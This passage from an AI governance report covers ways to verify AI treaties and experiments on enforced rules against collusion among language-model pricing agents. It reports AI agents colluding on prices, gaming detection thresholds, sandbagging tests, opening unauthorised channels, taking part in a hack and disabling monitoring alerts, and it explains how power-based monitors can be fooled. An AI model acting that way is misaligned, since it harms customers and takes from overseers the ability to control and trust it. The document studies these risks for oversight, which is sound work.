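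The third gap is that the principal, the person the AI agent acts for, can override the agent's commitment. Tennenholtz noted that the computer running the programs does not necessarily have the authority to carry out their choices. In the contract experiments, the game software made every payment, but outside such a game, a mayor who dislikes the agent's decision can send someone to open the valve by hand.

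| What Town B wants to know | Can a cryptographic proof or attested hardware show it? |
|---|---|
| Did this decision come from the model that Town A committed to? | Yes |
| Is that the model the auditor examined? | Yes, if the auditor recorded which model it was |
| Will the model keep to the deal in a new situation? | No, and tests give only partial evidence |
| Is Town A running another model somewhere else? | No, because they cover only the computers that take part |
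| Did the pumps do what the model decided? | No, Town B needs a meter |

These tools are most useful when a promise concerns the computation itself, such as which model answered a question. For a promise about how much water is pumped, a good meter at the pump may be more useful than any proof about the software. Promises between states about AI development are mostly about computation, but the state making the promise also controls the buildings where the computation happens.

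### What an agreement on AI would have to check

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the deal also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

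It is hard to see what an inspector would measure to check a promise to keep a person involved in decisions, because someone who approves every recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. Nuclear inspectors can measure neutrons from a missile, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

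Limits on training are more concrete, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Under a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four parts. Inspectors would need to know that:

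- the models and outputs a country has declared really came from the work it described;
- those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test;
- known data centres are doing nothing undeclared;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

Their paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent ways to find out.

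| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | A log of what each chip ran | A country may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| **Taps on the cables between chips** | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and similar sensors** | Activity that doesn't add up to the declared total | Engineers still have to solve technical problems and build trusted computers for the analysis |
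| **Whistleblower programmes** | Violations that staff know about | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Violations of any kind | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Violators could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. But Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. If one method fails, another may still detect the violation.

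Success at all four parts would show only that countries had followed the rules. Someone would still have to establish that a rule, such as a limit on training, reduces the danger that prompted it.

### How ready the tools are

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one of the cheaper ideas, which is to monitor the electric current a chip draws. The operator declares what the chip will do, such as answer users' questions. An inspector clamps a sensor to the power supply, records the current during declared work, then looks for any later current that doesn't resemble the recording. The inspector needs no examples of cheating. This is an advantage because detectors trained on known tricks have sometimes done badly against new ones.

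Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single Nvidia chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends heavily on an honest recording at the start. If the recording leaves out some of the permitted work, the monitor usually raises alarms constantly, so the problem is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss later training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training of their own, but this does not expose every corrupted recording.

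These are good results from a small test. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to it. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at the same rate as the one tested, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour and would need a way to decide which to investigate.

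More ambitious hardware would take longer to become available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, are the least mature. By one estimate in the paper, leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread, so a treaty signed today might wait five and a half to eight years for them. The extra circuitry might take up less than 1% of a leading chip, so the main obstacles are probably development, security testing and the time it takes to replace old chips.

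Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering with hardware to leave evidence, as it does with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and that governments should not demand hardware that nobody can tamper with. This seems sensible, because a state can eventually defeat almost any device in its own building, but doing so would be risky if it could not hide the damage.

Even perfect monitoring covers only the chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, so that smaller sites mattered, the search for hidden sites would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked for large and visible sites, located buildings containing about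 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

New chips are easier to track. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. An agreement could require tracking every chip from the factory, or stopping production if tracking failed. Ansari warns that this concentration may last only about as long as the best monitoring tools will take to develop.

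*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to use timing to check the location of chips that have already left the factory. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not what it is doing.

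### Pausing everything or permitting some training

If countries needed an agreement before better verification tools were ready, they could shut data centres down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort for sites that inspectors control, because an operator can cut the power from a single point. A shutdown would also stop a great deal of harmless and valuable work. Better verification may therefore help mainly by letting data centres stay open under an agreement, so that countries would give up less.

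A less drastic option is to ban training but let chips run approved models. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work or ask for cryptographic proofs, and check that all computing power was accounted for. Lui (2026) supports work on this approach in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, but warns against relying on it alone. The approach suits a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed training up to a fixed amount of computing would need methods that are probably harder to build.

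The choice of research therefore affects which agreements will be possible later. If engineers build only tools to verify a complete pause, diplomats who would prefer a partial limit may have no way to check it. Critch's argument about preparing for governance demands applies here, and some of the industry seems to agree. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, the firm that wrote it, builds such tools and so has an interest in the outcome.

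Governments also have to trust the research itself. An American sensor that only Americans have tested is unlikely to satisfy China, however good it is. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It adds that any practical arrangement would need further testing and input from public authorities and industry.

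### Catching a cheat and making it pay

Koopmanschap and Barten separate an agreement into its rules, the technical checks, and an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations. Their study covers only the checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a similar limit in its methods, which detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

Better detection makes a penalty more effective. A payment of just over 1 unit is enough to stop a town from overdrawing if the towns' meter detects every breach, but the payment has to exceed 2 units if the meter detects only half. If nobody collects the payment, it won't deter overdrawing, and even a perfect meter will only show Town B how much water it has lost.

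Companies in the same country can usually ask a court to enforce a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, because each party's promise to honour it depends on the other's. States mostly have to respond to violations themselves, by withdrawing from the deal, imposing sanctions or resuming their own training. The threat of such a response can be enough to deter cheating if the states will keep dealing with each other and a violator gains little before the others react. It fails in the situation that worried Fearon, where whoever cheats first gains a decisive advantage. Early detection is therefore valuable, but governments also have to agree on what an alarm means, and act, before the advantage becomes permanent.

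Engineers could instead build the penalty into the hardware. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance of computing that runs down as it works, and it needs a new licence to continue. If a country broke the agreement, its licences would not be renewed and its chips would stop. But it is hard to decide who should issue the licences. If either of two rivals could withhold them alone, it could stop the other's chips even when the other had complied, and if both had to agree, the one that broke the agreement could refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder. The governments would still have to choose those parties, and each would have to accept that foreigners could switch off its most valuable computers.

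## Do enforced rules restrain groups of AI agents better than instructions do?

Some researchers want to govern AI agents in a way that does not depend on the agents' good intentions, much as a chip that stops when its licence runs out does not depend on its owner's. They would build rules and penalties into the marketplace or network where the agents deal with each other. The usual alternative is to write the rules into each agent's prompt, the instructions it receives before it acts, and rely on the agent to follow them.

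In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts and training are not enough, because an agent that is good at pursuing its goal may break an instruction whenever doing so helps it reach that goal. They borrow a distinction from the study of human institutions, in which a norm states who must do what and when, and a rule adds a penalty for disobeying. "No town may pump more than a million litres a day" is a norm, and it becomes a rule when a fine is attached. People often obey norms out of conscience or to protect their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents of these motives, so they rely entirely on penalties.

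Their design has three parts. The first is a published list of rules that software can read. The second is a map, which they call a governance graph, of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. Town A might start in good standing, receive a warning the first time it overdraws, pay a fine the second time, and eventually lose access to the pumps. A month within its quota would restore its good standing, so a town that has been caught still has a reason to comply. The third part is a program that monitors public records, such as meter readings, and applies only the penalties on the map. It doesn't examine the agents' internal workings, so the same rules can cover any model, and a regulator can inspect the rules without seeing a company's code.

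### How heavy does the penalty have to be?

In the towns' dilemma, overdrawing gains a town 1 unit whatever its neighbour does. Suppose a water authority detects overdrawing with probability p and charges a fine F each time it does. The fine costs an overdrawing town p × F on average, so restraint is the better choice if

p × F > 1.

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
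| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

With a 25% chance of detection and a fine of 5, a town that overdraws alone can expect 3 − 1.25 = 1.75, less than the 2 it would get by restraining itself.

Better detection and a heavier fine are therefore substitutes. The authority can ask engineers for a meter that catches twice as many breaches or the legislature to double the fine, and either will deter the towns equally well. But the legislature cannot raise the fine indefinitely, because a town may be unable to pay it. At 10% detection the fine has to exceed 10, and a town never earns more than 3 in a year.

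False alarms also make better detection and heavier fines less interchangeable. If the meter wrongly flags a town that hasn't overdrawn with probability f, the town risks a fine either way, and the condition becomes (p − f) × F > 1. With 25% detection and 5% false alarms, the fine has to exceed 5, and a town that never overdraws loses at least 0.25 units a year on average. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms, a fine of just over 1.12 is enough, and the same town loses about 0.01. Raising the fine by law may be quicker than building a better meter, but it increases the loss from each false alarm.

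### A market that two firms can divide

The main test of Institutional AI used a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total supply sets the price. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had put language-model agents in charge of two firms that could each make two products. The price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity. In one setting, Firm 1 could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and Firm 2's costs were reversed.

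If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, its best choice is 60 units. Both prices then rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, at the customers' expense.

Dividing the market is itself a social dilemma for the firms, because either could earn another $200 by making 20 units of its rival's product, which would cost the rival $600. Yet the agents divided the market in all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported for this setting. Nobody had told them to, and they could not message each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes from round to round.

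### No rules, a written ban and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built on this experiment in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model once with itself and once with each of the others. The six pairings played 90 runs in total under each of three conditions:

- **No rules.** The agents' instructions were simply to maximise long-run profit.
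- **A written ban.** The prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing up the products and holding back production to raise prices. It warned that regulators might be watching, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.
- **Enforced rules.** A program looked for signs of collusion, such as both firms changing output in step or one firm dominating a product. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step was a temporary suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by complying, and a notice each round told them their own standing and their rival's.

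The researchers measured how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competition would produce. They combined the results into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The complete market division described above would score 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
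| **Runs scoring 3 or 4** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs scoring 4** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The average under enforced rules was 1.28 standard deviations below the average with no rules and 1.21 below the average with the ban, both large effects. All six pairings did better under enforced rules than under either alternative. If the rules had made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would have been about 3%. The ban had mixed effects, lowering the Grok pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60.

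The program regularly acted against firms rather than deterring them mainly by threat. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round than competing. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which should deter a firm if the chance of detection is above about 56%. At the 100% rate, a chance above 20% should be enough. Firms that kept dividing the market after several fines were therefore probably losing money.

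The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices also advised firms to diversify across products, and the score partly measured specialisation. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have helped to separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The program also detected collusion with much the same measures that the researchers used to score it, so firms may have learned to satisfy the measures without competing much harder. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines themselves.

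Fixed thresholds can also be gamed, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, to get relief from a penalty, a firm needed market concentration to fall to 0.65 or below on a standard index. In a market with two firms, one can hold 77% of a product's sales and still meet that test. Its share under competition in the example would be 64%.

### Bans that worked and fines that failed

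Other researchers have run similar tests in markets where firms choose prices. Some of their results support enforced rules, but others suggest that instructions work better than *Institutional AI* concludes.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) measures prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.57. A warning that regulators were monitoring the market lowered the average to 0.24, and a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharging lowered it to 0.08. Nobody told the agents about the penalty, so they saw only that high prices earned them less. With no regulator, the average was below the competitive price when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Garra ran each condition only seven times.

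A ban worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive level without a ban, but 29% below it when given a simple instruction to avoid collusion, in five runs per condition. The same model had colluded more when given a ban in the Cournot market. The game and the wording of the ban both differed, so it is hard to say which explains the contrast.

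*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a ban eliminated collusion between agents running on GPT-5.4. With a small DeepSeek model, however, the ban raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, compared with a competitive price of $1.47. The firms' profits also fell, so both firms and customers were worse off. More capable models may be better at working out what a ban requires.

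The same paper tested fines, which reduced collusion only slightly. Another copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a "warden" and could fine both firms, but collusive profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 on a scale like Garra's. The fines were probably too small to deter the firms, since even a firm that was certain to pay would have gained by colluding. Without a warden, collusion accounted for about 18% of each firm's profit. The warden was told to fine as little as possible, and its fines generally came to a few percent of profit.

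The evidence favours rules whose penalties exceed the gain from breaking them, but it does not show that instructions never work. The stronger argument for enforcement is that it does not depend on the firm's cooperation. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little incentive to add a ban to their own prompts, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

A regulator could also change the market itself. Garra's most effective measure was a third seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive level. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

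High prices are not always evidence of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that a cartel has to punish members who undercut it, and prices alone do not show whether it would. Agents may charge too much because they have misread the market, which calls for a different remedy. The timing of enforcement may also matter. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including the Cournot one, intervened while collusion was still forming. In the Cournot runs where the program acted, the first penalty took effect in about the fifth round on average. A regulator will often arrive much later, after the firms have been dividing the market for years.

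Reading the agents' reasoning may not help regulators much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports adjusting the small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The model's average price ranged from $1.49 to $1.77, but seven language models that read its written reasoning could not reliably tell the difference. The paper therefore proposes requiring agents to pass secret, frequently changed behavioural tests before they may set prices.

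### Ability can be hidden but not faked

Tests of this kind can mislead because an agent may do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study what a designer can achieve when agents' preferences and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an agent can pretend to be less able than it is but not more able, just as a weak chess player can't choose to play like a grandmaster.

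The first result extends the revelation principle, the trusted-broker argument in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof. The designer asks the agent about its preferences and abilities, recommends an action, and sets rewards so that the agent does best by answering honestly and obeying. No other set of rules can achieve more. The rewards must also deter the agent from combining the two kinds of cheating, by lying about its abilities and then disobeying the recommendation. The one-way nature of deception makes this easier, because the designer can ignore any lie that the agent lacks the ability to sustain.

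They then apply the framework to a designer who tests an agent before deciding how much freedom to give it. The result depends on how ability and alignment go together:

- **More capable agents are better aligned.** The designer can give the most freedom to agents that do well. Badly aligned agents cannot get it, because they lack the ability to pass. The designer does as well as if the agent's abilities and preferences had been known from the start.
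- **More capable agents are worse aligned.** The designer would like to restrict the strongest agents most, but they can fail the test and receive the freedom meant for weaker ones. The best policy is to give every agent the same limits, and testing is useless.

A water authority could therefore rely on tests of skill to decide which pump agents to trust only if it had reason to think that more skilled agents were also better aligned, which the theorem doesn't establish. The model is also deliberately simple. The agent picks a number that should match the state of the world, and its bias makes it prefer a number that is too high or too low.

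With several agents, the designer can do more. If the agents have distinct beliefs about each other, the designer can reward each one for reporting accurately on the others and, in theory, bring about any outcome. This requires rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit, which may be reasonable for the numerical rewards used in training, but not for fines on a town with a budget. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. The theory also assumes the designer already has a goal, whereas the two towns would first have to agree on one.

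### Knowing whom to fine

Penalties are useless if an agent can escape them by changing its name. If a marketplace suspends an agent for collusion, its owner can start an identical copy within seconds. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) therefore argues that an identifiable person or organisation operating the agent must be responsible for it, with records of what the agent did and which model it ran on. This is easy for the towns, because everybody knows who owns the pumps, but much harder in an online market with thousands of agents whose owners nobody has checked.

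Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a proposal from Tomašev and others in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) to give each agent a lasting cryptographic identity. The agent would sign its actions with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Its actions would go into a ledger that nobody can alter. The signature proves which key authorised an action, but somebody still has to keep a trustworthy register of who owns each key and refuse new keys to suspended owners.

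The Cournot experiment had a small version of such a record. Every penalty went into a log that the program could add to but not edit, together with a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. If anyone had changed the rules afterwards, the fingerprint would not have matched. A fined firm could use a log like this to check which rule it had broken and whether the penalty was the published one. Privacy law and trade secrets may prevent companies or countries from sharing a full log.

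### Who writes the rules, and will they work?

Building the program that watches the market is engineering, but choosing its settings is a policy decision. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the fines, defined a violation, and decided that missing some early collusion was better than punishing honest competition. Nobody is entitled to object to those choices in a simulation. In a real market, a competition authority could make them under powers a legislature gave it. The company running a marketplace could also impose them on its users, but it may profit from high prices if it takes a percentage of every sale.

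Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions that govern AI agents. One is that people should decide the collective goals and acceptable risks and answer to those affected, while agents work out how to pursue the goals. Another is that anyone subject to a decision should be able to contest it before an independent body. In the Cournot experiment, firms facing escalating penalties could regain good standing, but they had no opportunity to argue that they had done nothing wrong. Törnberg runs an online journal for AI research agents that puts several of the principles into practice, and wants researchers to test different rules on matched groups of agents. Such experiments can show whether agents keep to a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate.

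It is also unclear whether rules that work in simulation will work outside it. The researchers in these experiments knew exactly how demand responded to price or supply, so they could calculate the competitive outcome and use it to set their thresholds. A real regulator doesn't know this, and would find it harder to distinguish collusion from an ordinary concentrated market. Real sellers are also more varied, and differences between agents lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' main experiments. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level, but only 10% above it when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices.

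*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that real markets may make collusion easier, because they have regular seasons and the same competitors year after year. Its agents colluded about as much when demand varied randomly by up to 50%. That result is useful evidence about noise, but it is less useful as evidence about agents that look for ways around a rule.

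Törnberg recounts a case from July 2026 that suggests how far such agents may go. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firms in the Cournot experiment had no such channel, and a program that monitors only quantities and prices would not detect one.

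The water authority could reduce this uncertainty by running its monitoring program for a year without fines and sending engineers to check the pumps, both when the program raised an alarm and at random. That would give it rough figures for p and f, which it could use to calculate the smallest fine likely to work. It would have to repeat the checks once the fines began, since the towns' agents would then have a reason to hide their pumping.

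## What can law already do about conflicts between AI agents, and what does it lack?

A water authority that wanted to fine the towns for what their pump agents did could draw on plenty of existing law. Courts have long dealt with disloyal middlemen and price-fixing rivals, and many of the rules they use apply whether a person or a program made the deal. Lawmakers have since added a few rules aimed at AI. How much each rule helps depends on which conflict it covers, whom it binds, and whether anyone can measure what it regulates.

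### Deals made while everyone is asleep

Suppose an AI agent for Town A's water company sells a week's supply of water to an agent for Town B's water company. The sale would be a valid contract in nearly every US state. These states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows two programs to form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms.

The contract binds the companies, because in American law an agent in the strict sense must be a person, and a program is only a tool. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay the customer about C$800, including costs.

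Contract law is less certain when two programs make a contract on absurd terms. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left one trader's program without market data. The program fell back on a default price that its programmer had set, and sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the trader sued.

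Singapore's highest court ruled for the trader in 2020, by four judges to one. A court can cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was making a basic mistake, but a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so the majority asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote it. That test works for a program with a default price typed into it. But nobody types in the prices that a language model offers, so a court would have to decide whether the model had recognised the other side's mistake, and the model's written reasoning may not be reliable evidence of that.

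Courts also seldom cancel a contract just because the price was bad. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people represented by the weaker model got worse deals and hardly noticed. In an ordinary market, courts would generally uphold those deals.

Agency law has a good rule for agents who serve more than one party, but it applies to people. An estate agent breaks a duty of loyalty by secretly taking a commission from the other side, and may act for both buyer and seller only if both agree after learning the relevant facts. The same rule would suit an AI controller that ran a reservoir for two towns. But if an AI shopping agent steers its user towards whichever seller pays the agent's developer most, the user generally has to rely on the terms of service and on laws against deceiving consumers. A legislature could give developers a duty of loyalty, but proving a breach would take many comparisons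 between what the agent recommended and what else it could have found, because a single poor recommendation may be a mistake.

### Shared pricing software

Competition law protects customers from sellers who agree not to compete. It binds the sellers, and sometimes the firm that supplies their software, but someone usually has to prove there was an agreement.

The leading American case on pricing software concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their leases and that its software used the data to push up the rents they all charged. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the settlement, its software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage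 may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. The company also agreed to remove or redesign features that held back price cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

Most of these terms limit what goes into the software. A monitor can check how old the records in a data feed are without working out what rents would have been in a competitive market. Regulators can seldom calculate those rents outside a simulation, so a rule about inputs is easier to enforce.

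Two new state laws limit how businesses use shared pricing tools. Since December 2025, New York has restricted software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry and applies to any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressing another business to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get these cases to trial.

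None of this clearly covers the firms that divided a simulated market between them without exchanging a message. American law allows a firm to watch and respond to its rivals' prices, as long as it decides for itself. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels who had sued over the hotels' use of the same pricing software. By then the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other, and the court held that each hotel's separate licence for the software did not restrain trade. Two sellers would be even harder to sue if their agents ran on different models and learned separately to keep prices high, because there might be no agreement to find, even though customers would pay the same inflated price as under a cartel.

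### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act binds the companies that provide AI systems and, to a lesser extent, the organisations that use them. It classes software that serves as a safety component in a water supply as high-risk, so the towns' pump agents could qualify if the towns were in the EU. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Once they do, they will require a provider to consider misuse that could foreseeably result from its system's interaction with other AI systems, and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors that such interaction causes. After the system goes on sale, the provider will have to keep monitoring it and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

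However, each provider has these duties only for its own system. Suppose one company supplies Town A's agent and another supplies Town B's. Both companies test for errors, document everything and keep their agents within the instructions. Both agents then overdraw, because each town wants its own agent to. An inspector could find that each provider had complied, and the Act makes nobody responsible for the two systems together.

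Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public safety, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One way they can show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, welcome this as the first time a governance framework has included such risks. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on these risks.

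They also call the code only one part of what is needed. Testing agents separately can give false assurance, because agents that pass can still carry out a cyberattack together by dividing it into tasks that each look harmless. They wrote that government AI safety institutes were only starting to develop ways to evaluate interacting agents. A company can therefore have a duty to assess a risk before there is an accepted way to measure it.

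Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz contrast ships, which broadcast their identity, position and speed, with AI agents, most of which are practically invisible. Shipping also has rules for encounters. When two motor vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its right must give way, so both captains know who should turn. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for two agents competing for the same resource.

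Another European law may help people injured by AI products. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with a product when deciding whether it is defective. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from either. These rules are probably the closest Europe has to a law on harm from interacting systems, but the victim still has to show a defect, and an agent that overdraws because its town wants it to may not be defective.

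### Standards for agents

Official standards for AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on standards that would help agents work together securely. It covers open protocols, research into agents' security and identity, and technical standards that industry will help to write. In Europe, according to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, the official standards bodies are due to produce standards that replace the code of practice by 2027.

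Such standards are voluntary until a law, a customer or an insurer requires them. They are best suited to miscoordination, such as when two agents are both trying to complete a sale but use incompatible message formats. They can also make other rules easier to apply, for instance by giving agents a common identity system. A standard could let Town B's agent confirm that a message came from Town A's, but it would not give either agent a reason to leave water in the reservoir.

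### The White House accord

AI companies face a social dilemma of their own. Each may gain by testing less and releasing sooner, though all could lose if one has a serious accident. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that addresses part of this problem. Its four commitments include internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to review how well the controls work.

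Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give the responsible staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, describing the result as "multiple layers" of oversight: internal reviews, then outside auditors, then directors who read the auditors' reports.

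The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

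The safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce them. In the terms of *Institutional AI*, the accord is a norm that nobody has turned into a rule. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation.

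A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells customers that it keeps its models under control but doesn't, a state may be able to sue it for misleading them. A company that signed the accord and then ignored it might face such a suit.

Competition law could also limit future agreements between the companies. Several developers have called for slower development, and Duball describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest of them. Rivals that privately agreed to delay their products would be restricting supply, which competition law normally forbids. Even if they had good reasons, they might need Congress to permit such an agreement.

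### What an auditor can check

Some of the promises are easy to audit. An auditor can find out within a day whether a safety team exists and has a budget, whether the board committee has met, and whether the company has written standards. Checking whether the controls work takes more effort. The auditor might trigger a test alert without warning and time the staff's response, or pick past alerts at random and trace what happened to each.

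Sampling works poorly for rare failures. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen agent runs and finds no failures can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail, but a company with a million runs could still have nearly 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise a failure and that the records are complete. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor would therefore want a log that the agents could not access.

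Nobody can yet certify that a model is aligned, because tests of its behaviour give only partial evidence. The accord's commitment to monitor alignment therefore depends on unfinished research.

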